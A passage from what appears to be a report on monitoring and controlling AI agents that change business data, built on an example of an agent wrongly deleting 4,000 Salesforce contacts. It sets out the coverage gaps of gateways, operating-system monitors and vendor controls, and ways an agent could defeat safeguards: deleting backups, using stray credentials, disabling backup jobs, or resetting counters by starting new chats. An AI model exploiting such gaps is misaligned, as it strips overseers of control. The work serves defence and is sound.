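Critics say that log monitoring detects harm without preventing it. It cannot prevent the deletion that triggers the alert, and in the running example it may not prevent any of the 4,000 deletions. Log monitoring is therefore a poor choice as the only protection against a fast mistake.

Log monitoring is much easier to add than a gateway, though. The company doesn't have to reroute traffic or change how its agents connect, and the checks don't slow the agents down. If the monitoring tool breaks, the agents keep working, but unmonitored. The company may also have to pay for the logs. Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release of its Purview risk monitoring for agents for June and July, but only for customers with a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 license.

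The bigger advantage of application logs is that they can include agents nobody registered. CrowdStrike says Falcon Shield finds both authorized and unauthorized agents and links each one to the person who created it. Mitiga claims that in recent customer deployments it found more unauthorized applications than the security software on employees' computers did. It gives no numbers, but the claim is believable because an employee can connect two online services without installing anything, and a log of authorizations would still record the connection. The logs also cover actions that use stolen tokens, such as the ones attackers took from Salesloft's Drift chat product in 2025.

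Log delays matter much less for this purpose. An employee might connect an unknown assistant to the company's files in the morning and not ask it to do anything risky for weeks. Even if the authorization took several hours to appear in the log, the security team could revoke it that afternoon, before the assistant had deleted any files.

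## Making changes reversible

If a monitoring tool raises its alert after the last contact has been deleted, the company can only try to get the contacts back. Some vendors and researchers assume that some harmful changes will pass every check, so they would have agents work mainly where someone can undo the results. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for software that runs agents' actions, argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. The manager in the running example couldn't sensibly review 4,000 deletions in advance, but would soon notice that important customers were missing.

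### Recycle bins and old versions

Most large SaaS applications use soft deletion, which hides a deleted item but keeps it for a set period so that someone can restore it. Version history makes edits reversible by keeping earlier copies of an item.

| Application | Deleted items | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Up to 15 days | Old values of up to 20 fields per record type, if an administrator has turned on tracking |
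| Google Drive | 30 days in the trash | Yes, but for uploaded files only 30 days or 100 versions by default |
| SharePoint in Microsoft 365 | 93 days | Yes, up to a limit that an administrator can set |

Salesforce keeps a deleted contact for fifteen days before erasing it. That is plenty of time for the sales team to notice a missing contact if they call the customer every week, but they might not notice for months if the customer orders only once a year.

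An agent can also bypass soft deletion. Google Drive's API can either move a file to the trash or delete it permanently, so a company should give its agents a tool that can only move files to the trash. If an agent erases 4,000 email addresses in Salesforce, Salesforce's tracking may have the old addresses, but somebody has to write a script to restore them.

### Staged changes and backups

Staging keeps a change separate from the live data until someone accepts it. Pull requests do this for code, and drafts do it for emails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that stages an agent's changes and by default takes a snapshot after each command. The agent can return to any snapshot, and go forward again if that was a mistake.

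*Cordon* (2026) applies staging to a whole task. The software holds the agent's reversible changes and its outgoing effects, such as emails, until it has validated them together. In the running example, a reviewer or a program would check the 4,000 deletions as one batch, which looks far more suspicious than any single deletion.

Salesforce doesn't stage the deletion of contacts, but a company could build a substitute. A custom tool could mark a contact for deletion and hide it from the sales team's lists, and a scheduled job could delete marked contacts after 30 days. The agent would get this tool instead of the one that deletes contacts. If it marked the wrong contacts, the manager could unmark them, with their links to other records intact. The hardest part would probably be making the company's reports and mailings ignore marked contacts.

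A backup is a separate copy of the data. Salesforce sells a product that regularly backs up a customer's records and configuration, including the settings of its Agentforce agents. A backup can keep deleted records longer than the Recycle Bin does, and it can keep the old values of changed fields, but it lacks everything people have entered since the last copy.

### Which actions can be undone

*POLAR* (2026) takes its definition from planning theory: an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. Business software needs a stricter test. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

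| Class | Example | What remains after an attempt to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Deleting a contact that is still in the Recycle Bin and that nobody has replaced | Nothing of consequence |
| Reversible at a cost | Charging a customer twice, then refunding one payment | Fees, and a customer who went without the money for a few days |
| Irreversible | Emailing the customer list to an outsider | The recipient's copy |

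Sharing a file can fall into either the first class or the last. Withdrawing the link undoes the mistake if nobody has opened it, but doesn't remove a copy that someone has already downloaded. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, but Waghmare and Sufi class a message intended for outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is safer because the recipient may already have read the message.

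The class can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor. So an agent that operates a browser could lose an employee's half-written note by closing a tab.

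The same study sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, labeling 203 as changing something and 115 of those as irreversible. These labels are drafts. Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, matching the labels for 75 and judging 67 less recoverable than labeled. The study also didn't measure how often agents use each tool. Still, a company that relies on undo should expect it to fail for many of the tools that make changes. Tools whose changes can't be undone are the obvious candidates for human approval.

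MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no standard label for an action that can be reversed only at a cost or within a time limit, such as 15 days. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) catalogs eight ways agents' effects on other systems can go wrong and concludes that MCP's standard labels don't fully express any of the capabilities that would prevent these failures.

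### Restoring the 4,000 contacts

Suppose the agent deletes the contacts between 3:00 and 3:20 on Tuesday afternoon, and the manager notices at 10:00 on Wednesday. The company's last backup ran at midnight on Monday night.

Restoring the whole database from that backup would bring back the contacts but discard 34 hours of everyone's work. Restoring only the contacts would lose just the edits made to them on Tuesday before the agent started. The Recycle Bin is better than either, because it has each contact as it was when the agent deleted it. Restoring a master record from the bin also restores the detail records that Salesforce deleted with it.

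But the company has been working for 19 hours without these contacts. Suppose colleagues have re-created 60 of them because the customers called or wrote. Restoring the originals produces 60 pairs of duplicates, and each record in a pair has some information that the other lacks. The company also links its record of each installed machine to a contact, and colleagues have assigned 25 of these machines to other people. Salesforce restores a link only if nobody has replaced it, so those 25 machines stay with their new contacts. Some of the new links may be correct because the customer has a new person in charge, but others may be wrong because a colleague just needed a name to complete a form.

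Other software may have reacted too. If the company's mailing tool copies changes from Salesforce, it may have dropped all 4,000 people on Tuesday night. When they reappear, it might add them as new subscribers, including those who had opted out. Any messages that an automation sent because of the deletions have already gone out.

After all this, the restored database contains the original duplicates again, and the manager still needs someone to remove them.

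### Undoing one agent's changes

The company wants selective undo. According to *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, selective undo should produce the state that would exist if one past operation had never happened but all the later ones had. This is hard because later operations may depend on the one being undone. According to the paper, if another person has since overwritten the same value, undoing the earlier write should have no effect.

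Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. An agent edited a file, then someone else did, and the researchers tried to remove only the agent's edit. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

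They also tested a database update that restores an old value only if the row still contains what the agent wrote. For the 4,000 blanked email addresses, a script could restore the old address only where the field is still blank, which would preserve any address a colleague has entered since.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a larger test, on changes to the software around an agent rather than to business records. In all 300 tasks, restoring a full snapshot failed to keep the later valid changes. More selective methods did better but became less reliable when the undone change and a later one affected the same structure. In both studies, the changes came one after another. Restoring a busy customer database would be harder because people and automations keep editing it during the restoration.

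Selective undo also requires a list of what the agent changed, which is hard to compile if everything is logged under the manager's name. Changes that other automations made in response to the agent may be logged under yet another name.

### Research on undo for agents

The GoEX design has two ways to undo an action. The runtime can have a language model write a reverse operation, such as a command that restores a deleted row, and test it on a small copy of the data. It can also use versioning, for example by keeping a database transaction open until the user accepts the result. Versioning guarantees that the action can be undone, but it can make other users wait. If an application supports neither method, the runtime can first save its own copy of the data, such as an email it is about to delete. When an action can't be undone, the design limits the damage by restricting what the agent can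 access. Patil and colleagues published no measurements of how well any of these methods worked.

A reverse operation often needs information that the original action destroys. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore gives each tool one part that saves what a reversal will need, one that performs the action and one that reverses it. For instance, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and contents. A tool that deletes a contact could save the contact and its links in the same way.

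*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents agents that repair failures in cloud systems. The software records each action and, if a repair makes things worse, undoes the actions from last to first. It refuses destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, the agents solved nine with undo and retry, but only three when they retried without undoing the failed attempt. Undo can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer. However, the system allows only one agent to make changes at a time. This restriction is impractical in business software, where a sales team may need to edit contacts while an agent is updating them.

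Irreversible actions, such as sending emails and making payments, need different treatment. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds them until the rest of the task has succeeded. In 500 trials with a real mail receiver, the task failed or the software canceled it, so no email should have been sent. The table shows how many were sent anyway.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
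|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reversing completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Holding the email until the task succeeds | 0 |
| The same, with the email tool wrongly labeled as reversible | 300 |

Holding also let through all 500 emails that should have gone out. But Atomix doesn't check whether the task itself makes sense unless a customer adds that check. In the running example every deletion succeeds, so without the check Atomix would treat the job as complete and make the deletions final.

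An agent told to repair its own mistake may repeat a change that has already succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem in simulated business services, including a customer database, where a change succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. Two small open models completed 84 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On tasks they could do normally, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 47 percent of the time. Agents that simply retried often repeated the change, such as charging a customer twice. Two newer commercial models did no better with simple retries, recovering about 21 percent of the time. Their recovery rate rose to 97 percent when every simulated service recognized and ignored repeated requests. An agent that restores contacts by creating them again could also create duplicates, so the restoration tool should check whether each contact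 already exists.

Some undo features also cover less than a user might expect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always rewind, from its effects on the outside world, which software can reverse only in part. Rewinding the manager's chat to before the cleanup would make the agent forget the deletions but would not restore the contacts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an undo log that records only file operations made through the agent's own tools, so it would not include a deletion in Salesforce. Undo is also uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and reversing outside effects was even rarer.

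### Whether an agent could delete the backups

Critics point out that an agent able to delete data may also be able to delete the copies, and this is largely true of recycle bins. A Google Drive user can empty the trash, and so can an agent with full access to that user's files. Salesforce's older programming interface has a command that permanently removes records from the Recycle Bin. An agent that can delete only through the hosted MCP server has no tool for this, but one with the broader traditional scope might. Even a well-behaved agent might empty the bin to finish a cleanup or free storage.

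The usual answer is to protect the copies with separate credentials. In Google Drive, for example, an administrator can restore files for 25 days after a user empties the trash. The manager's agent can't reach those files, though an administrator's agent could. An independent backup gives more protection if it has its own account that no agent's token can open. This protection fails if the agent can use the other credential. A coding agent might come across a backup key in a configuration file, and an agent that operates a browser can use any site where its user is signed in.

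With enforced retention, the storage service blocks anyone from deleting a copy before a set date, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping a credential secret. Amazon's S3 storage service offers two retention modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the date, while in compliance mode nobody can, including the account's owner, except by closing the account. Compliance mode comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a protection be tamper-proof, and it answers the objection for copies that already exist.

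An agent with administrator rights could switch off the backup job, so the company needs an alert when a scheduled backup doesn't arrive. Backups made before an agent damaged the data can also expire before anyone notices. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers blanked email addresses 40 days after the agent blanked them, every remaining backup contains the blanks.

Keeping copies for longer helps with that but creates a legal problem. People in the European Union can ask a company to erase their personal data, but a locked backup keeps a customer's details until the lock expires. If the company restores from that backup, it has to erase those details again.

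## How many of an agent's actions each check sees

Companies need undo and backups both for harmful actions that a check wrongly allowed and for those that no check received. People who favor checks inside the application suspect that the second kind is common, because an agent can act through channels other than the tool calls that gateways and security services inspect. Vendors have mostly answered with claims about their own products. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counted the actions instead, and found no earlier study that had compared a control's coverage with the operating system's record.

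### Fifteen paths and eight placements

The researchers first listed the paths by which a model's decision can take effect and found 15. One is a tool call sent over the web to an MCP server, which is how the agent in the running example deletes contacts. They then took eight placements for a check from products in use, ranging from no check at all to a monitor in the operating system. For each combination of path and placement, they worked out whether the check would receive the action. Some answers depend on how a company sets up its systems, so the table counts only the paths that a check covers in every setup.

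| Placement of the check | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
| Plain gateway | 1 | The content of the tool calls that pass through it |
| Gateway, with other network traffic blocked | 1, and the block prevents another | The same |
| Gateway that also carries tool calls within the agent's machine, with other network traffic blocked | 3, and the block prevents another | The same |
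| The agent program's own permission system | 5 | The tool's name, its inputs and the session |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Everything that either one can read |
| Policy engine inside the agent program | 5 | The input values, but not the tool's name or the session |
| Operating-system monitor | 13 | File names, network addresses and which program acted |

The monitor with the widest coverage records the least detail about each action. In the running example, it could detect that the agent's program had connected to Salesforce, but not the tool's name or the contact's ID, so a deletion would look much like a query. The monitor also records what every other program on the machine does, so someone has to separate the agent's activity from the rest.

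Five of the 15 paths can be covered only by the operating-system monitor. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining the other types of check adds information but not coverage. That is slightly too strong, because their own analysis includes two paths that a gateway can check in some setups but the permission system can't.

Most of the products the researchers classified have narrow coverage. Gateways are the largest group, and the researchers found only one control that enforces rules from the operating system. Based on its documentation, they count Microsoft's Agent 365 tooling gateway as a plain gateway.

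### What happened to 15 replayed actions

The researchers then tested real products at each placement. Their 15 test actions cover only four of the 15 paths. An agent program replayed the actions without a language model, so every run attempted the same ones. A separate sensor in the operating system recorded what happened, and the researchers checked each product's own records against the sensor's.

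Before each run, their software sent an action that the check was supposed to refuse, and started the run only after the refusal appeared in the records. Without this step, a check that was still starting up would have looked like one that missed every action.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. An agent program's permission system, combined with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, checked all seven and missed the other eight. The operating-system control missed every tool call but checked seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and stopping one.

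Between them, the two setups checked 14 of the 15 actions. The researchers didn't run them together, but they recommend combining checks at different layers, and this result supports that.

The operating-system control scored well below what the design analysis suggests. A monitor in the operating system could in principle cover 13 paths, but it sees only the kinds of operation that its developers have written code to intercept. The researchers tested a young research system, presented in *ActPlane* (2026). It failed to load on two versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, before they found one that worked. A more mature product might get closer to 13.

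People who build such checks also support the main conclusion, that a check covers only what passes through the point where it runs. *ActPlane* makes the same point about tool-call checks in general, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports it as a limitation of its own policy engine. Toyoda and colleagues also repeated the plain-gateway test with a second agent program and got identical counts, so the result probably doesn't depend on one program's design.

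The numbers for the remaining eleven paths come only from analysis. The researchers drew up the list of paths with help from two AI models, and another team might divide the paths differently, which would change every score. More importantly, "checked" means only that the action passed through the check, so a gateway could get a full score for the 4,000 deletions even if it allowed all of them.

### Coverage of a customer database

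The scores weight every path equally, whatever an agent uses it for. In the running example, all 4,000 deletions take the one path that a plain gateway always checks, so the gateway would receive every deletion despite scoring one out of 15. The operating-system control missed every tool call in the test and would probably receive none of the deletions. The scores are more useful for judging a coding agent, which can do a lot of harm to files on its own machine without touching a SaaS application.

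The missed paths also matter less if the gateway holds the only suitable Salesforce token, an arrangement that the study didn't test.

The study also didn't test checks inside the application. All eight placements are on the agent's side, in its program, its network traffic or its machine. By the researchers' reasoning, a check in Salesforce should cover every path that ends in a change to a Salesforce record, but not paths that end elsewhere.

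### Coverage of each kind of agent

The researchers controlled the machines their agents ran on. A company that uses a vendor's agent often doesn't control those machines, and its options for monitoring and blocking the agent's actions then depend on the kind of agent.

| Check | Connected agent | Embedded agent | Browser-operated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | Yes | Yes, if the vendor applies the same rules to its own agent | Yes |
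| Security service or hook | If the agent's platform has an interface for it | If the application's vendor has an interface for it | If the agent's maker has an interface for it |
| MCP gateway | Yes, for calls sent through it | Only for MCP calls that leave the vendor's systems | No |
| Operating-system monitor | Only on the company's own machines | No | Only on the company's own machines |
| Browser extension | No | At most the user's conversation with the agent | Only in browsers where the company has installed it |

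A company can put a monitor on a manager's laptop, but Salesforce won't let a customer install one in its data centers. The score therefore drops from 13 paths to zero for an embedded agent, and for a connected agent that runs entirely in its vendor's cloud, such as a chat assistant on a website.

The records available to a customer can vary across a single vendor's products. Anthropic announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that business customers could retrieve transcripts, including tool calls, from two of its agents. The beta covers Claude Code on a developer's machine, but not Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. A company whose developers use Claude Code both on their machines and on the web would have transcripts for only some of their work.

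### Embedded agents

Suppose the sales manager gives the cleanup to an Agentforce agent instead of Claude. The agent and the database are both inside Salesforce, so the deletions never cross a network that the company controls. Obsidian Security's *Stop Destructive and Irreversible Agent Actions* (2026) argues against gateways because they have nothing to inspect when a call stays on the platform. If the agent then contacted another firm's application through MCP, a gateway might receive that call, but the contacts would already be deleted.

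An outside check on these deletions would need an interface from Salesforce like the one Microsoft provides in Copilot Studio. Obsidian Security's *Inline Enforcement vs Passive Monitoring* (2026) explains that blocking has to wait until each vendor provides such an interface. In August 2026, Obsidian said its own blocking worked only for Claude and Microsoft Copilot. On other platforms, it could find the agents, map their access and flag risky settings, but it couldn't stop an action.

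In November, Obsidian Security added several ways to block actions, according to Help Net Security. Its *AI Agent Runtime Security* lists where the company's policies now apply.

| Agents | Obsidian's support in August 2026 | Support in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic agent | Blocking | Blocking, and holds in Claude Code |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio agents | Blocking | Blocking |
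| OpenAI Codex, a coding agent | Not listed | Blocking |
| Agents that reach supported applications through MCP | No proxy of its own | Blocking through its new proxy |
| Agents behind a customer's own gateway, or in-house agents | Not listed as live | Verdicts that the customer's software enforces |
| Agents built into Agentforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake | Discovery and risk detection | Discovery and risk detection |
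| Agents built into Workday and Databricks | Not listed | Discovery and risk detection |

The November additions mostly help with connected agents, but also with in-house agents, which Obsidian said in August that this kind of check couldn't reach. They don't add blocking for the agents built into Agentforce, Workday or ServiceNow, which work closest to a company's customer and personnel records.

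Obsidian's marketing claims broader coverage than its August statement does. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Guardrails* promises real-time enforcement "across every AI platform you run", and another Obsidian announcement says the product blocks harmful actions by agents on n8n, Google Vertex and Amazon Bedrock, all of which the August statement excludes. The August statement is more believable because Obsidian names the platforms and admits a gap that could cost it sales. In the same statement, Obsidian warns that any vendor claiming to block actions on every platform is exaggerating.

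At least one competitor, Akto, goes further than Obsidian and says customers can configure its product to block flagged activity in Agentforce. Akto may have a method that Obsidian doesn't use, or its product may block something other than the individual action, such as the user's next message. A buyer can find out by asking Akto to stop an Agentforce agent from deleting a test contact and then checking whether the contact is still there.

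Without such a product, the company has to rely on the controls that Salesforce says Agentforce inherits. A flow that protects contacts with open opportunities should therefore work against an Agentforce agent. Administrators can also require a person to confirm an action, but Adversa AI reports in *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* that they have to turn this on separately for each custom action, and that until they do, an agent may send emails or contact outside services without confirmation. Adversa AI also reports that nobody has published an independent test of how well Salesforce's runtime confines these agents under attack.

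Salesforce's Agent Fabric product can find agents built on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms and add them to an inventory. In *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane*, the analyst firm Futurum Group accepts that claim but says Salesforce hasn't yet proved that it can enforce rules on those agents as it does on its own. Finding another vendor's agent is evidently easier than stopping it, so buyers should treat the two as separate features.

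### Checks in the browser

An agent that operates a browser makes no MCP calls, but the company may be able to check its actions in the browser. The usual tool is an extension, a small program that runs inside the browser and can read and change the pages it displays. In the running example, an extension could recognize a Salesforce contact page and cancel a click on Delete before the browser sent anything to Salesforce. It could also read whatever the page displayed about the contact, such as a recent email or an open opportunity.

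The extension would have trouble telling the agent's clicks from the manager's, though a limit on speed would avoid the problem. The extension's rules would also depend on the layout of Salesforce's pages, so a redesign could break them, just as it could break the rules of the older cloud access brokers.

The first products of this kind have the more modest aim of finding out which AI tools employees use. Help Net Security's *Reco enhances AI Runtime with browser-based AI security and automated remediation* describes Reco's Browser Guard, whose first phase reports which employees use which tools, how often and through which accounts. Reco planned to begin early access to blocking in July 2026. In 2025, Obsidian Security announced an extension with features for finding unapproved applications and AI tools. These features would help a security team discover that the manager had started using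 a browser agent, but would not help it judge whether the agent should delete a particular contact.

Reco also planned to release blocking for tool calls in October 2026. Its promise of real-time enforcement across all connected applications was vague, perhaps because the company made it before the feature was available.

A browser extension works only where the company has installed it, and some agents use a browser in their vendor's cloud, where the company can't install one. Salesforce receives the deletion in either case, so for agents that use a browser, a check inside the application has a clear advantage over the alternatives.

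### A test with planted actions

Testing organizations have begun preparing to test products like these. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO, 2026) published draft guidelines in June that cover gateways, controls inside agents, browser components, operating-system controls and features of agent platforms. SecureIQLab (2026) published a test plan in March for products that check AI systems as they run. The plan defines AI security as a layer that "mediates all interactions" between users, models, data and tools. But none of the controls in the guardscope runs received every action, so a tester should measure how many of an agent's actions a product receives before judging how well it checks them.

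A company could adapt guardscope's method to its own applications by using the application's log in place of the operating system's:

1. Create several hundred dummy contacts in a test account, each with a unique name and email address.
2. Set the product to record its decisions without blocking, and confirm that it records a first test action.
3. Have a connected agent, an embedded agent and a browser-operated agent each delete 100 contacts from a fixed list.
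4. Wait for the application's log to arrive, then look for a matching decision in the product's records for every deletion in the log.
5. Turn on blocking, repeat the test with new contacts and count how many remain.

Step 4 measures how many actions the product receives, and step 5 measures how many it can stop. The delay in Salesforce's log files doesn't matter here because the tester can wait a day. The log may have gaps, but the tester can check it against the list of contacts that have disappeared. Disclosures are harder to test because reading a contact doesn't change it. The tester has to rely on the log or have the agents send the dummy data to a mailbox that the company controls.

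Suppose a gateway has a matching record for all 100 of the connected agent's deletions and none of the 200 made by the other two kinds of agent. Its overall score is 33 percent, but the company should weight the results by the share of changes each kind of agent makes in its own software. If connected agents make 95 percent of all agent changes, the gateway receives 95 percent of them. The company might accept that coverage for sales contacts and reject it for payroll.

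If all of a company's agents were connected and the gateway matched all their deletions, the people who favor outside checks would be right about coverage at that company. A large share of unmatched deletions would support putting the checks in the application. The result can change without any decision by the company, because vendors often add agents to their applications that are switched on by default. The company should repeat the test when a vendor releases a new agent, and check at least once a quarter for agents that nobody announced.

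## Whether fixed rules or a model should judge an action

A gateway that receives all 4,000 deletions still has to decide what to do with each one. Its decision service can apply fixed rules or ask a language model whether the action is appropriate.

Fixed rules give the same result for the same facts, so a security team can test them before an agent runs and can sometimes prove that they never allow a certain action. A model can take into account the purpose of an action and details that nobody thought to put in a rule. For example, a rule that compares names and addresses would treat two people named Maria Garcia who share a sales@ address as duplicates. A model might use the job titles in their records to tell them apart.

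### What a policy has to take into account

A policy is a function that takes a proposed action, its context and its history, and returns a verdict:

*policy(action, context, history) → allow, hold or deny*

Either a set of rules or a model can judge an action based on the action itself, its context and the history. The action consists of the tool's name and inputs. The context covers facts about the user, the agent and the record, such as whether a contact has an open opportunity. The history is what happened earlier, including the agent's previous actions.

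Many rules apply to each action without taking earlier ones into account. The agent in the running example deletes one record per call, so a limit of 100 records per call never stops it, but a limit of 100 per hour does.

| Deletion attempted | Records in this call | Contacts already deleted this hour | Limit of 100 per call | Limit of 100 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | Allow | Allow |
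| 100th | 1 | 99 | Allow | Allow |
| 101st | 1 | 100 | Allow | Deny |
| 4,000th | 1 | 3,999 or 100, depending on the rule | Allow | Deny |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents a policy engine called FORGE, whose rules are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. In FORGE's style, the hourly limit could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :-
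    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "delete_record"),
    tool_arg(a, "record_type") = "Contact",
    ContactsDeletedInPastHour(n),
    n >= 100.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and each comma means "and". The rule denies an action if it would delete a contact and the agent has already deleted at least 100 contacts in the past hour.

FORGE's policy language has no built-in notion of time, so other software has to keep the count and supply it to the rule as a fact. That software should count by user, not by conversation, or the agent could reset the count by starting a new chat. Even then, an agent that kept retrying could delete 100 contacts an hour and finish in about 39 hours, so someone has to respond to the first denial.

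FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. It has no separate verdict for holding an action, but a rule can deny an action until an approval appears in the history. The researchers tested this on a group of agents that assess drug safety. Without the rule, the agents queried a US government drug database 40 times in 15 trials before getting the required approval. With it, FORGE blocked every such query, the agents obtained approval and tried again, and all 15 final answers were still correct. The agents got these approvals by calling a tool, but a company could have a person grant them. A similar rule stops a coding agent from pushing code until security scans have covered every recent edit.

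With a finite set of facts, the kind of Datalog that FORGE uses always produces one definite answer, and software can check a set of rules for contradictions before anyone relies on them. But the answer is reliable only if the facts are correct. If the count of deleted contacts is wrong, FORGE will still apply the rule to it.

### Rules in customer-service tests

Several research teams have tested fixed rules on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service. An agent deals with a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database of airline bookings or retail orders. The agent has a written policy to follow, for example on which bookings a customer may cancel, but the airline tools don't enforce it and will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it. Salesforce's deletion tool similarly checks the user's permission but not whether the contact is a duplicate.

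In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, as the agent. In 78 percent of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error. They wrote four short checks that compare a proposed change with the policy and the database before it is made. The checks raised task success from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 trials. A repeat with 750 trials gave almost the same gain.

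Blocking an action can raise task success because a wrong cancellation leaves the final database incorrect, whereas a blocked agent can try something else. In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

The checks varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked action.

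| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change leave the number of passengers alone? | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was as consistent as the cancellation check, but its results were wrong. Only the cancellation check clearly helped the agent finish its tasks. Removing any other check from a five-check version slightly increased task success. The researchers tested the checks on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the checks might make more errors on new tasks.

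The retail tools already block many forbidden changes. When a set of checks was added to them, task success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, but the difference could be chance and came largely from a bug in one check. A company should therefore find out what an application already enforces before writing its own rules.

A larger test of FORGE used three newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Together, the models completed 1,968 trials with FORGE and 1,968 without it. The agents had the written policy in their instructions in both cases.

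| | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Tasks completed in all four trials | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Average time per trial | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Average model cost per trial | $0.257 | $0.266 | $0.256 | $0.261 |

FORGE blocked 246 tool calls in 199 of the 1,968 trials, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of those trials. The blocked calls included 42 cancellations of ineligible bookings, 24 refunds to the wrong place and 22 attempts to add baggage that the customer hadn't requested. The agents made these mistakes without being attacked. The manager's agent makes the same sort of mistake, but in these trials a written rule covered it.

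Task success doesn't measure everything such rules prevent, because the benchmark mainly grades the final state of the database. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials got full marks.

FORGE's airline rules require the customer to confirm a change, but they accept any earlier confirmation in the conversation, even one for a different booking.

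### Turning a written policy into rules

Somebody has to write these rules, and FORGE's airline and retail policies each have several dozen. A language model can translate a written policy into rules, but it makes mistakes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how many. Their system works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It goes through the whole policy five times.
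3. Ordinary software compares each candidate with the list of tools, and repairs or rejects any that can't work.
4. The software keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced, and stores each one with the sentence it came from.

In the third step, the software found defects in 29 of 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. One retail clause told agents to verify the customer's identity at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including those for verifying identity, until the agent had verified the customer's identity. Some airline candidates would have required the customer's permission just to look up a flight's status.

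A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong requirement. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations through the rules, which blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations. A company that keeps logs of its agents' actions could test a new rule the same way at almost no cost.

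Yu and colleagues then tested the surviving rules, ten for the airline and five for the retailer, with a fairly small open model as the agent. To avoid grading the rules against themselves, they counted violations using a separate set of rules they had written by hand.

| | Without rules | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that violated the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
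| Retail changes that violated the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Airline task success | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail task success | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Both differences in task success could be due to chance, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, because most of its earlier changes had been violations. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, so enforcing its rules consistently could not have prevented them.

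The written policy required agents to get the customer's confirmation before making a change, but it did not specify whether one "yes" could cover several changes. If each change needed its own confirmation, the airline agent without rules violated the policy in 66.3 percent of its changes. If one "yes" could cover several, it did so in 36.8 percent. In the running example, the manager would have to confirm 4,000 deletions individually under the first reading, but could authorize them all at once under the second. Whoever writes a fixed rule has to choose one of these readings or something in between, such as one confirmation for every 50 contacts.

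### Tracking where data came from

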